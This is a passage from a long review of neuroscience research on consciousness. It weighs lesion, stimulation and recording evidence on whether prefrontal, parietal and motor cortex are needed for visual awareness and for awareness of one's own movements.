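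The reply also objects that every picture in the experiment was clearly visible, so the test could not address the theory's central claim, which concerns the difference between seen and unseen stimuli. This is a fair objection, and Ferrante and colleagues say they did not set out to identify the neural correlates of consciousness. But it doesn't explain the missing prefrontal response when the picture gave way to a blank screen. People's experience changed at that point, and the theory had predicted that prefrontal cortex would respond to the change.

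In a commentary published with the results, supporters of integrated information theory take the results as confirmation that posterior cortex is sufficient and that neither the prefrontal cortex nor global broadcasting is necessary. They attribute the missing synchrony to the small number of electrodes in early visual areas, and suggest that the relevant rhythms may be slower than they had predicted. But the prefrontal cortex was intact and active in the people who saw these pictures, so the results can't show that they would have seen anything without it.

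The outcome also bears on theories other than these two. It counts against higher-order theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of experience, but not against those in which it holds only a pointer to that content. Good decoding from posterior cortex fits recurrent processing theory as well as it fits integrated information theory. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige argue that an experiment of this kind tests a class of prediction, so its result counts for or against every theory that shares the prediction. In their judgement, the test did not reduce the number of theories in contention.

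Better recordings can fill some of the gaps. Ferrante and colleagues had no data from single neurons, which gave the clearest prefrontal signals in the monkey experiments. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Denser electrodes could reveal whether prefrontal neurons carry information about a face's orientation after all, and whether they respond when the face disappears.

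The recordings could not show whether a person needs those prefrontal neurons to see the face. Supporters of integrated information theory predict that someone whose prefrontal cortex alone stopped working would still see faces but lose whatever the region adds, such as an evaluation of them. Supporters of workspace theory consider the prefrontal cortex necessary and predict a loss of awareness.

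## Does awareness survive damage to prefrontal and parietal cortex?

No one is known to have lost the whole prefrontal cortex and nothing else, but surgeons have removed large parts of it on both sides of the brain. In the 1930s the neurologist Richard Brickner described Patient A, who had lost much of both frontal lobes in surgery. Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back …?*, retell Brickner's story that the man toured the Neurological Institute in a party of five, two of them distinguished neurologists. No one noticed anything unusual about him for more than an hour, until someone drew attention to him.

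### The large removals

Boly and colleagues, who favour the back of the cortex as the basis of awareness, collect several such cases.

| Patient | Damage | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A (Brickner, 1936 and 1952) | Most of the prefrontal cortex on both sides, sparing Broca's area, which serves speech | Passed as normal in company |
| KM (Hebb and Penfield, 1940) | Large removal on both sides to treat epilepsy | IQ rose |
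| A woman described in 2000 | Massive damage on both sides, cause unclear | Poor at tasks that depend on the frontal lobes, but perception preserved |
| A man described in 2001 | An iron spike passed through both frontal lobes | Worked, married, raised two children and never complained of problems with perception |

Researchers disagree about the extent of the damage. Boly and colleagues call KM's removal "near-complete", but Hebb and Penfield themselves put it at about a third of the frontal lobes. The frontal lobes include the motor areas, so KM lost more than a third of his prefrontal cortex, but Hebb and Penfield's own diagram shows much of its upper part still in place. Defenders of prefrontal theories point out that pictures of Patient A's brain show large areas of prefrontal cortex remaining on the right. Other patients had operations for psychiatric illness in the 1940s and remained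 fully conscious, but each lost only some prefrontal areas.

The evidence that these people were aware comes mostly from conversation, everyday conduct and intelligence tests. Blindness would have been obvious from these, but a slightly dimmer view of the world or a poorer sense of how well one had seen something would not. The cases are therefore strong evidence against the idea that seeing requires all of the prefrontal cortex on both sides, but they are compatible with a theory on which the cortex these patients had left was enough.

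Neurologists have also seen patients who seem almost cut off from the world after nearly complete damage to the outer surface of the prefrontal cortex on both sides. Few of these cases have been published in detail, because the patients can't take part in formal tests. Patients who don't respond may be unaware, or they may be aware but have no inclination to act. Damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes, especially the anterior cingulate cortex, can cause a similar state called akinetic mutism, in which patients follow the examiner with their eyes but don't obey instructions. According to Boly and colleagues, those who recover typically say they were conscious all along but lacked the motivation to respond. We don't know whether patients with damage to the outer surface would say the same. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012) reported that even self-awareness survived extensive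 damage on both sides to the anterior cingulate, the medial prefrontal cortex and the insula, a region folded beneath the frontal and temporal lobes.

Comparable damage at the back of the brain is extremely rare, so there is no equivalent list of patients. Boly and colleagues instead look at people left in a vegetative state by head injuries. About half of them have frontal damage at first, but it does not predict who will recover. Damage to the rear of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two hemispheres, is associated with a 214-fold higher risk of a permanent vegetative state. But this damage may simply be a sign of a very severe injury, and the comparison concerns whether people are conscious at all, not what they see.

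### Finer tests on smaller lesions

In *Causal role of prefrontal cortex in the threshold for access to consciousness* (2009), Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues looked for a subtler loss. They briefly showed digits, followed by a mask, to patients with fairly small lesions confined to the prefrontal cortex. Patients needed easier conditions than healthy people before they reported seeing the digit, particularly if the damage was at the front of the left prefrontal cortex. The difference remained when patients had cues for where or when to attend. It was larger for reports of seeing the digit than for naming it, and when patients reported seeing a digit, they named it about as well as healthy people.

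Del Cul and colleagues concluded that the prefrontal cortex contributes causally to conscious perception. Boly and colleagues accept the result but call the rise in the threshold slight, and note that the digits were shown for only 16 milliseconds. Because the patients still saw the digits once conditions improved, Boly and colleagues think the damaged areas affect how easily something becomes conscious but are not part of the experience. The prefrontal cortex could plausibly do this by influencing visual areas, since damage to its outer part on one side weakens their responses to stimuli on the opposite side and makes those stimuli harder to detect.

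A study of stroke patients connects this work to the dispute about switching. In *Ischemic lesions to the inferior frontal cortex slow perceptual switching*, Fritsch, Michely and colleagues (2026) tested 23 people who had had strokes in the territory of the right middle cerebral artery at least six months earlier, nine of whom had damage to the inferior frontal cortex. The patients watched an ambiguous rotating sphere. Among the 21 with usable results, each percept lasted an average of 19.3 seconds in those with inferior frontal damage and 14.1 seconds in the others. When the sphere really changed direction, the two groups were about equally accurate (88 and 85 per cent) and equally quick to respond.

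This fits the slower switching that Weilnhammer and colleagues produced with theta-burst TMS over the same region. But the direction of the effect is not settled. Michel's *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex* describes another TMS experiment, from 2021, that shortened percepts by inhibiting the inferior frontal cortex. The statistics in the stroke study are also weak. The main analysis gave a p-value of 0.026, but a simpler check that shuffled patients between groups gave 0.072. The strokes that reached the inferior frontal cortex were also much larger, averaging 45 cubic centimetres against 5 for the others. Fritsch and colleagues adjusted for size, and if anything larger strokes went with shorter percepts, but the adjustment can't be precise with eight patients in one group and thirteen in the other.

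If the effect is real, it shows that prefrontal damage changes when one percept gives way to another, but it doesn't show any loss of the percept. People with inferior frontal damage who watched a rotating sphere said its direction was unclear only 3 per cent of the time.

### Seeing less, or knowing less about what one sees

A person can see as well as before but become worse at judging how well they saw. Suppose someone identifies 75 of 100 faint shapes correctly and rates each view as clear or unclear. She says "clear" for 60 of the 75 she got right and 8 of the 25 she got wrong, so her ratings help predict which answers are correct. After an injury, she still gets 75 right and still says "clear" 68 times, but now for 51 of the correct answers and 17 of the errors. That is 68 per cent of each, so her ratings no longer help distinguish correct answers from errors. Psychologists call this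 a loss of metacognitive sensitivity.

Prefrontal damage can cause a partial loss of this kind. In 2014 Stephen Fleming and colleagues studied seven patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex. The patients made visual judgements as well as comparison groups did, but their confidence in those judgements was up to 50 per cent less accurate. The accuracy of their confidence in their memories was unimpaired, so they had not lost a general ability to assess themselves.

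Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues had reported something similar in healthy people in 2010. They applied theta-burst TMS to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides in 20 volunteers. Afterwards the volunteers identified shapes as accurately as before, but they rated the shapes they got right as less visible, and their ratings predicted their accuracy less well.

Daniel Bor and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in 2017. Their first experiment compared separate groups of people who received TMS at different sites, and their second compared each person with and without effective stimulation. Neither showed an impairment. They had excluded participants whose ratings they considered unsuitable for the analysis. An impairment appeared when they included these people, but they regarded that result as invalid. Eugene Ruby, Brian Maniscalco and Megan Peters objected in 2018 that the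 exclusions had discarded about 30 per cent of the participants. In their computer simulations, exclusions of this kind did not reduce false positives. They argued that the combined data favoured an effect of TMS. Bor and colleagues defended their null result in a reply.

The effect in volunteers is probably small, if it exists, because it depends on whether nearly a third of the participants are included. The lesion result is harder to dismiss. But neither result bears directly on whether the prefrontal cortex is necessary for seeing, because the patients and volunteers could still identify the shapes and described many of them as visible. Supporters of prefrontal theories reply that an experience may require at least some sense that something is there. That is possible, but nobody in these experiments had lost that sense entirely.

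### What electrical stimulation of the prefrontal cortex does

Stimulating the temporal lobe through an implanted electrode can change how a face looks. If prefrontal cortex also represents the face, or selects it for awareness, stimulating prefrontal cortex should also change how the face looks or make it disappear. Raccah, Block and Fox looked for such effects in decades of patients' reports in *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?* (2021).

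In one study of 67 patients and 1,537 sites across the cortex, patients noticed an effect from electrical stimulation at up to about 67 per cent of sites in areas such as the primary visual cortex. The rate was lowest at the very front of the prefrontal cortex, where nobody noticed anything. Patients almost never report effects when the doctor only pretends to turn on the current, so imagination can't explain much of this pattern.

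The results vary within the prefrontal cortex:

- In the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, stimulation had an effect at 17 per cent of 172 sites in 22 patients. They reported smells, tastes, bodily sensations and emotions, but never a change in what they saw.
- In the anterior cingulate cortex, patients have reported fear, pain, an urge to laugh and other feelings. Two felt a determination to get through some approaching difficulty, which one of them compared to "driving into a storm".
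- On the outer surface, the area most prominent in prefrontal theories, Raccah and colleagues found only a handful of published cases. All involved the rear part of the region.

Some of the outer-surface cases did involve seeing. In 2000 one patient reported a church, a castle and a big room. Another had the impression of a young man in the next room and could describe his clothes, but she also compared the experience to an idea or a thought. In a 2020 study, stimulation at similar sites made patients think of a children's game or of a person, without any visual image. Another patient saw a series of faces and said that the doctor's face kept turning into someone else's. This may be the only known case in which stimulating the outer prefrontal cortex changed something a person was already looking at. It is uncertain whether it did, because he had seen similar faces while looking at the doctor's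 coat.

Raccah and colleagues think the lack of changes to ongoing perception challenges both higher-order and workspace theories. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* cites the same research as support for the workspace theory, because stimulating prefrontal cortex does produce conscious experiences. But those experiences, such as a smell or a surge of determination, tell us little about whether seeing a face depends on this region.

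The null results from stimulating prefrontal cortex are weaker evidence than they look. In the earlier example of 100 mixed prefrontal cells, half fired 15 times a second for upward motion and half fired 10 times. If a current added 5 impulses a second to every cell, the rates would become 20 and 15, but the total difference between the two groups would still be 250 impulses a second. Any area that responds to that difference would receive the same signal as before. In a patch of temporal cortex where most cells prefer faces, the same current would strengthen the signal for a face. Real current affects cells less evenly, and Raccah and colleagues expect that it would disturb a mixed code at least somewhat. They also acknowledge that stimulating the posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain, often produces no reported effect either.

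When doctors stimulate the brain, they usually just ask whether the patient noticed any change, which could miss a small rise in the threshold for seeing. Stockart and colleagues point out that researchers can also time the current to arrive at a chosen moment after a picture appears. They mention a recent experiment in which stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, deep beneath the cortex, did not affect the perception of barely visible stimuli. The same test on the outer prefrontal cortex would be far more informative.

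### Neglect, extinction and Bálint's syndrome

Parietal damage can affect awareness much more strikingly. After a stroke in the right hemisphere, often around the junction of the parietal and temporal lobes, some people stop noticing things on their left, a condition called neglect. They may leave the food on the left half of the plate or shave only the right side of the face. In a related condition, extinction, a person sees an object on the left when it appears alone but misses it when another appears on the right at the same time. Damage to the parietal lobes on both sides can cause Bálint's syndrome, in which a person sees only one object at a time. One such patient, RM, often saw the colour of one letter combined with the shape of another, even when he could look at them for several seconds.

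In extinction, the visual areas may be intact, and they keep responding. In 2000, Geraint Rees and colleagues scanned a man with right parietal damage while he looked at pictures. Pictures on his left that he failed to see still activated V1 and later visual areas in his damaged hemisphere. So a response in these areas is not always enough for seeing.

The brain can also use some of what the person misses. In 1979, Bruce Volpe, Joseph LeDoux and Michael Gazzaniga showed two pictures at once to four patients with extinction. The patients could rarely name the picture on the left, and some denied it was there, yet they judged whether the two pictures were the same with at least 88 per cent accuracy. Martha Farah and colleagues cautioned in 1991 that this comparison needs less information than naming. Healthy people who saw one of the pictures through a blurring film showed the same pattern.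 Some of the patients may therefore have seen the left picture, but poorly, much as Phillips argues about blindsight.

In 1988 John Marshall and Peter Halligan showed a woman with neglect drawings of two houses, one of which had flames coming out of its left side. She said the houses were identical, but usually chose the one without flames when asked where she would prefer to live. Later researchers found patients who preferred the burning house. That preference also suggests that the flames influenced the patients' choices, but not that the patients understood they were flames.

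Several findings suggest that these patients fail to attend to one side, but that the basis of their visual experience is largely intact. In 1984 Michael Posner and colleagues found that patients with parietal damage responded to a target on the affected side much more normally if a cue had already drawn their attention there, but had great difficulty if the cue had drawn it to the other side. Patients can also be slower to notice the left of two positions when both are in the right half of the visual field, which the loss of a fixed part of a visual map would not explain. Neglect also affects imagination. In 1978 Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti asked two patients to picture the cathedral square in Milan. The patients left out the buildings on their left, then named many of them when they imagined standing at the opposite end of the square.

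In scalp recordings from patients with neglect, the first abnormal response to stimuli on the neglected side came about 130 milliseconds after the stimulus, in parietal areas that the stroke had not destroyed. A second came when later areas would normally send signals back to V1 and its neighbours. Parietal damage may therefore prevent awareness partly by weakening feedback within visual cortex, which would be consistent with recurrent processing theory. Workspace theorists can equally argue that the information never reached the wider network. The evidence doesn't decide between these explanations. But if a patient can see an object on the left once something directs attention to it, the destroyed tissue isn't necessary for seeing that object.

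Researchers can use binocular rivalry to test patients with neglect without making objects on the left and right compete, because both pictures appear in the same place. Yoram Bonneh and colleagues reported in 2004 that rivalry alternated abnormally slowly in these patients, which agrees with TMS evidence that parietal cortex affects the pace of rivalry. But the patients still saw each picture in turn, just as people with Bálint's syndrome still see one object.

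### Could other tissue be doing the work?

Prefrontal theorists point not only to the tissue that lesions spare but also to the brain's ability to reorganise after damage. In people with damage to one side of the prefrontal cortex, the intact side becomes more active when a picture appears in the part of the visual field that the damaged hemisphere would normally handle. Prefrontal theorists also argue that information is spread widely across prefrontal neurons, so a lesion has to be very large to remove it all. This is more credible because damage to one side of the prefrontal cortex sometimes has little or no measurable effect on working memory, even though nearly everyone agrees that the prefrontal cortex contributes to it.

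The most dramatic evidence that awareness depends on frontal and parietal cortex comes from monkeys. *A little history goes a long way …*, a historical account of consciousness research, describes how Nakamura and Mishkin removed frontal and parietal cortex from one hemisphere, then made further lesions that cut off visual cortex from the frontal and parietal cortex of the other hemisphere. The monkeys behaved as if they were blind, and did not recover. Visual cortex alone was apparently not enough for them to use visual information. But the lesions went far beyond the prefrontal cortex, so its share of the effect is unknown. A monkey that could see but couldn't connect what it saw with any action might also behave as if it were blind.

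These replies can be tested. If the information is widely shared, losses should grow with the size of the lesion and become severe when little prefrontal tissue remains on either side. If other areas take over, suddenly silencing the prefrontal cortex should do more harm than an old injury, as silencing V1 did in Quintana and colleagues' mice. A researcher could train monkeys on Hesse and Tsao's moving-spot task, then silence the outer prefrontal cortex on both sides, sparing the frontal eye field so that the animals could still move their eyes normally. If the monkeys still followed the spot on one picture and then the other, and the activity of their face neurons still changed to match, reorganisation would be an unlikely explanation. A defender could still say that another area had taken over at once, but would be giving up the claim that seeing requires the prefrontal cortex.

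## Is motor cortex needed for awareness, even of one's own movements?

The effects of damage suggest that awareness does not depend on the primary motor cortex (M1), although judged by correlation alone, M1 would be as good a candidate for its basis as the prefrontal cortex. In most experiments on awareness, people press a key to report what they see. M1 activity predicts these reports at least as well as visual cortex activity does, because M1 sends the command to press the key. M1 also has rich connections with sensory, parietal and premotor areas, and it does more than move the body. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes activity there related to silent speech.

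A stroke in M1 weakens or paralyses part of the opposite side of the body. The person still sees and hears normally, and usually knows about the paralysis. Such a stroke leaves the other M1 intact, so illnesses that affect both sides are a better test. In Foix-Chavany-Marie syndrome, damage on both sides to the lower part of the motor cortex and nearby tissue leaves people unable to speak, chew or move the face at will. They still understand speech and can often write their answers. In amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), motor neurons in M1, the brainstem and the spinal cord degenerate. People with advanced ALS may be able to move little except their eyes, but many use them to hold long conversations. Neither illness destroys all of M1, and ALS sometimes spreads to other frontal areas and affects thinking. But neurologists know of no loss of sight or hearing caused by damage to M1.

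### An unseen number that prepares a hand

Information can also reach motor cortex without awareness. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked people to press a key with one hand if a number was larger than 5 and with the other hand if it was smaller. Just before each number, another number appeared for 43 milliseconds between strings of random letters, which kept people from seeing it. People responded about 24 milliseconds faster when the hidden and visible numbers were assigned to the same hand. Scalp recordings and functional MRI showed that the hidden number had begun to activate the motor cortex controlling its assigned hand, even when the visible number was assigned to the other hand.

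Critics questioned whether the brain had worked out the size of the hidden number, because the hidden numbers also appeared as visible ones and people might have learned to connect each shape directly with a hand. Either way, motor cortex distinguished between numbers that people did not see. The hidden numbers produced weak, brief activity, so this experiment alone can't rule out that stronger motor activity matters for seeing, but the patients with damage to M1 make that unlikely.

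### How people know that they are moving

If awareness of anything depends on motor cortex, it should be awareness of one's own movements. That awareness has several parts. Someone reaching for a cup can be aware of wanting to reach, of the arm moving, and of whether the movement is going as planned.

People know surprisingly little about the movements they make. *Forward Modeling Mediates Motor Awareness* (Carota, Desmurget and Sirigu, 2010) describes a 1998 experiment by Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod in which people drew lines straight ahead on a tablet. They could see only an image of the line, not their hand, and the experimenters sometimes tilted the image by up to 10 degrees. People then had to move the hand to one side to make the line look straight. They did so easily but reported that the hand had gone straight ahead. In another experiment, 13 people followed a target with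 a joystick. None of them noticed that the distance they had to move the joystick varied from 6 to 24 centimetres between sessions. People do retain some record of such corrections, because those who have unknowingly curved a reach can reproduce the curve afterwards.

A common explanation is that the brain compares each movement with a prediction:

1. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it uses a copy of the command to predict where the limb will go and what the movement will feel like.
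2. Signals from the limb take about 70 milliseconds to process, so the brain stores the prediction until they are ready.
3. The brain compares the two. It corrects small errors automatically, and the person notices only an error too large to correct.

On this account, the sense of moving comes from the prediction, while noticing that a movement has failed requires the comparison. Carota and colleagues support this with the case of GL, a woman who receives no sensory signals from her limbs. She knew when she was bending her finger and how hard she was pressing, but could not tell whether the movement was going as she expected.

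### Urges and movements evoked by current

While mapping the motor cortex in awake patients, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield often made a patient's hand move by stimulating M1. He later wrote that when he asked patients about it, they always answered, "I didn't do that. You did." They knew that the hand had moved, which they could have seen or felt, but they did not experience the movement as their own action. So M1 activity strong enough to move a hand does not produce a feeling of having willed the movement.

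Stimulating the supplementary motor area gave a different result. This area lies on the inner surface of each hemisphere, just in front of the part of M1 that controls the foot. Fried, Katz and colleagues stimulated 299 sites on the inner surface in 13 people with epilepsy (*Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, 1991). At 15 sites, in four patients, the current produced an urge to move or a feeling that a movement was about to happen. At six sites, in three patients, it produced the feeling of a movement that did not occur.

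A stronger current at an urge site sometimes produced a movement, though not always the one the patient had felt an urge to make. One woman felt an urge to move her right leg inward at 4 milliamps, but when Fried and colleagues raised the current to 5 milliamps, her right shoulder turned instead. The urge was therefore not just a weak form of the command that moved her. Such urges are also rare, and in a later series of 452 stimulations in this part of the brain, only two produced an urge without a movement.

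The contrast was sharper in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues, 2009), which studied seven people having surgery for brain tumours. Stimulating the right inferior parietal cortex gave patients a strong desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the same area on the left side of the brain made them want to move their lips or talk. With more current, they believed they had moved, although electrodes recorded no activity in their muscles. Stimulating the premotor cortex made patients' mouths and limbs move, but they firmly denied moving.

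Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, quotes some of the patients. After a weak parietal current, one man said he had felt a desire to lick his lips. After a stronger one, he said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" Without prompting, the parietal patients spoke of "will", "desire" or "wanting to", whereas Fried's patients had felt urges that seemed to go beyond their own will. During premotor stimulation, another man bent his left wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, but said no when the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything.

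The experiment is remarkable but small, with only three or four patients for each kind of stimulation. It is also strange that the patients whose premotor cortex was stimulated felt nothing, since a moving arm sends signals back to the brain whatever caused the movement. Christensen, Lundbye-Jensen and colleagues (2010), in *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, point out that healthy people easily notice a single muscle twitch caused by TMS. They suggest that the tumours, or perhaps sedatives, had affected the patients.

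Christensen and colleagues tested healthy volunteers instead. They blocked signals to and from the forearm and hand with a tight cuff, or to and from the legs with a spinal anaesthetic, then gave half-second bursts of TMS. People rated how strongly they felt a movement, from 0 to 5. Although the blocked limb could neither move nor send back signals, people still felt it move after bursts over M1 or the dorsal (upper) premotor cortex, but not after bursts over a parietal site. In the main arm experiment, with ten people, the block weakened the feeling from M1 but had no reliable effect on the feeling from premotor cortex. The researchers infer that premotor cortex sends sensory areas a copy of the movement command, and that people experience this copy as movement.

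This seems to contradict the 2009 finding that premotor stimulation produces movements that patients don't feel. But a surgical electrode and a magnetic coil may affect different cells, and the premotor cortex is large enough that the two studies may have stimulated different parts of it. The parietal results are not directly comparable either, because the surgeons used four-second trains of pulses and mostly stimulated sites further to the side than the one in the TMS experiment.

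### Stopped hands that seem to keep moving

If premotor cortex compares movements with predictions, disrupting it during a voluntary movement should leave a person unaware that the movement has failed. *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness of voluntary actions* (Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues, 2020) tested this during brain surgery. Twelve patients repeatedly turned a handle with the right hand. Eight said "OK" while the movement was going normally and "STOP" when they noticed any difficulty. The other four answered a question about the movement immediately after the stimulation.

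Current applied to premotor cortex stopped the hand completely, but patients said "OK" on eight of nine trials. In a version where they were questioned afterwards, they said on all four trials that they had made the movement correctly. Patients don't always miss a stopped hand, because they noticed on all ten trials when the current was applied to the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives touch and position signals from the body.

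Fornia and colleagues excluded four premotor trials on which the current also interrupted speech. A naming task showed no sign that patients were just repeating the same word. But the researchers tested the two sites in different patients, and they never stopped the hand by other means during premotor stimulation to see whether the patient would notice. They also asked only for spoken reports, and people can know about a failed movement without saying so. For example, some patients who deny that an arm is paralysed still hold a bottle between their legs to open it with the other hand.

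These results resemble anosognosia for hemiplegia, in which patients deny that one side of their body is paralysed. Carota and colleagues recount Vilayanur Ramachandran's conversation with a patient whose left arm was paralysed. When he asked her to clap, she moved her right hand as if it were meeting the left, and said that she was clapping. In 2005 Anna Berti and colleagues mapped the stroke damage in such patients and found that it most often included premotor cortex. They proposed that these patients still intend to move and predict the result, but can no longer compare the prediction with signals from the limb.

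Strokes large enough to paralyse one side of the body usually damage several areas. In the same year, another group, led by Hans-Otto Karnath, implicated the insula in denial of paralysis. Fornia and colleagues found that the premotor sites they stimulated lay on long connections to the parietal and temporal lobes, and that all five patients with denial whose scans they examined had damage to the same connections. Both the stimulation and the strokes may therefore have disrupted a wider network.

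Premotor cortex probably helps people notice that a movement has failed. It does not seem necessary for the experience of moving, because Fornia's patients apparently had that experience while electrical stimulation was disrupting part of their premotor cortex. But some of the area was still working, so the evidence supports this conclusion only for the stimulated part.

### What parietal damage takes away

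Carota and colleagues describe evidence that damage to the parietal cortex delays people's awareness of their intention to move. In a 2004 experiment led by Angela Sirigu, people watched a spot move round a dial and pressed a button whenever they liked, then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the desire to press. Healthy people reported feeling the desire 239 milliseconds before the press, and patients with parietal damage only about 50. Muscles become active 110 to 120 milliseconds before a button registers the press, so the patients probably became aware of wanting to move about 60 to 70 milliseconds after their muscles became active. They may have inferred the intention from feeling the movement.

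Parietal damage can also make people misjudge what their hands are doing. In 1999 Sirigu and colleagues showed patients with parietal damage either their own hand or an experimenter's hand making the same gesture. When the patients made the gesture clumsily and the experimenter made it smoothly, the patients mistook the experimenter's hand for their own on nearly 90 per cent of trials. This fits the idea that they experienced the movement they had intended and had trouble comparing it with the one they had made.

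But these patients still knew that they were moving and reported a desire to move, even if it came late. Disrupting parietal cortex also does not always make people unaware of their movements. In *Selective Inhibition of Volitional Hand Movements*, Desmurget, Richard and colleagues (2018) stopped voluntary hand movements by stimulating another parietal site. Fornia and colleagues note that all the patients knew they could not move. Of these regions, parietal cortex therefore has the strongest evidence for a role in the conscious intention to move. It is less certain that the intention depends on parietal cortex, because stimulating the supplementary motor area can also evoke an urge to move and because one-sided damage leaves the other parietal lobe working.

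### Does M1 contribute anything to the feeling of moving?

Vibrating a tendon at the wrist can make a motionless hand feel as if it is bending. In 2002, Eiichi Naito and colleagues found that M1 was active during this illusion. However, *Differential Contributions of Vision, Touch and Muscle Proprioception to the Coding of Hand Movements* reports that illusory hand movements come with activity in the muscles that would produce the real movement. M1 may therefore be responding to the feeling of movement. A related illusion arises when people keep a hand still and watch a video of it moving. In *Brain Regions Associated to a Kinesthetic Illusion*, Kaneko, Blanchard and colleagues (2015) found more activity in premotor and parietal cortex during this illusion than when people watched someone else's hand, which produced no illusion.

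Brain implants allow researchers to separate an intention from the movement that normally follows it. In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) worked with a 27-year-old man whose spinal injury had left him unable to move his hand. A decoder used signals from 96 electrodes in M1 to detect when he intended to close his hand, and a sleeve then stimulated his forearm muscles to close it. The researchers could also move his hand when he had not intended to, or switch off the sleeve so that his hand did not move when he intended it to. He used a clock to report when he had felt the intention.

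When the sleeve was off, average firing in M1 began to rise 14 milliseconds after the time he gave for his intention. Earlier recordings from the supplementary motor area and nearby cortex found changes 700 to 1,500 milliseconds before people felt an intention. But M1 fired even more strongly when the sleeve moved his hand without any intention, so strong firing there is not enough to produce the feeling. The 14-millisecond figure is also uncertain, because he reported his hand movements as happening about half a second earlier than they did and may have misjudged his intentions by a similar amount. The firing of eight of the 66 neurons was correlated with the reported time of intention, and about three would be expected by chance. Noel and colleagues do not claim that M1 is necessary or sufficient for intention.

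Maoz reports in *Tracking the emergence of intentions in the human motor cortex* that a decoder can reliably detect a commitment to act from motor cortex about 250 milliseconds before movement. People say they are already aware of their decision by then. If their reports are accurate, this signal comes too late to be what first makes them aware of it.

M1 may have more to do with the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused a movement. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials in which the same man tried to make a movement and the sleeve sometimes produced the opposite one. He could not see his real hand, but a virtual hand on a screen also made either the intended movement or its opposite. He nearly always felt responsible when both hands did what he intended, and nearly always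 denied it when neither did. When only one did, his answer depended partly on the phase of a roughly 8 Hz rhythm in M1 a quarter of a second before the movement. In scalp recordings from healthy people, rhythms over M1 and the supplementary motor area before a movement also correlated with ratings of agency, and with changes in how these areas interacted with parietal, temporal and prefrontal cortex.

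These results fit the idea that M1 affects how the brain compares an intention with its outcome. But they are correlations, and the more precise recordings come from one man with years of practice using an implant. TMS provides a more direct test. *Modulation of Motor Awareness* (Salatino, Sarasso and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Patrick Haggard and Elena Magno in which a pulse over M1 delayed people's movements but hardly changed when they thought they had moved. Their experience of moving seems to have arisen largely before the command left M1, or outside M1.

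There is little evidence from people with damage limited to M1. Carota and colleagues mention one such patient who could still predict how long a movement would take by imagining it, which patients with parietal damage could not do well. M1 is necessary for many voluntary movements, but nobody has shown that the intention to move, or the feeling of moving, requires it. It may still influence how strongly a person feels a movement or claims it as their own.

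## Why does activity in a region not identify the neural property behind awareness?

Neurons in late visual cortex follow the percept more closely than those in V1, but this doesn't show which neural property makes activity conscious, because the two regions differ in many ways. If region A follows awareness, region B doesn't, and A's neurons fire for longer, then sustained firing could be what makes A's activity conscious, but so could another difference between the regions.

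### Four regions and five properties

Suppose researchers know whether activity in each of four regions follows what people see. The regions in this table are invented.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Does its activity follow awareness?** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** |
| Recurrent loops with neighbouring areas | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sustained firing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
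| Wide connections across the brain | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Neurons that respond to whole objects | Yes | No | No | No |
| Activity that increases with attention | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The table shows that responding to whole objects can't be the property behind awareness, because region 2 follows awareness without responding to them. An increase with attention isn't enough, because region 3 has it and doesn't follow awareness. But recurrent loops, sustained firing and wide connections each fit the table perfectly, as does any combination of the three, or any one of them combined with an increase with attention.

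With four regions, a row of the table can be filled in only 2⁴ = 16 ways. A property unrelated to awareness, with random answers, would match the top row one time in 16. Out of 50 such properties, about three would match on average. With ten regions, the chance of a match falls to one in 1,024, so studying more regions should help.

Comparing more regions helps less than their number suggests, because their properties tend to change together. From V1 forwards, neurons respond to larger parts of the visual field and to more complicated things, their activity tends to last longer, and they have more direct links with the frontal and medial temporal lobes. Adding another region further along the same route does little to separate these properties. This is partly why the gradient from V1 to inferotemporal cortex (IT) has never settled the argument between theories. Recurrent processing theory,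 global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory each link awareness to a different property, and late visual cortex plausibly has all of them.

Even the top row, whether a region's activity follows the percept, is hard to fill in. V1 activity follows the percept more closely in BOLD than in neuronal firing. A "no" for prefrontal cortex (PFC) may mean only that the scanner failed to detect activity that follows the percept. M1 gets a "yes" whenever people report what they see by pressing a key, because M1 helps control the key press.

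Researchers have to separate these properties, for instance by removing one while the experience stays the same. Experiments without reports attempt this. Cohen and colleagues (2024) note that two candidate signatures of conscious processing disappear when people don't have to report what they see. One is activation of frontal and parietal cortex, and the other is the P3b, a late wave in scalp recordings. If people still see the stimuli, then neither signature is needed for seeing, at least at the size these methods can detect. Stockart and colleagues observe that researchers have put less work into separating awareness from what comes before it, such as differences in arousal, attention or expectation, than from what comes after it.

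### Neurons that take turns between two faces

In October 2026, Janis Hesse, Doris Tsao and colleagues reported in a preprint that the same neurons represented both a face that a monkey presumably saw and one that it presumably didn't. This is a harder case than any in the table, because we can't distinguish the seen face from the unseen one by which region represents it.

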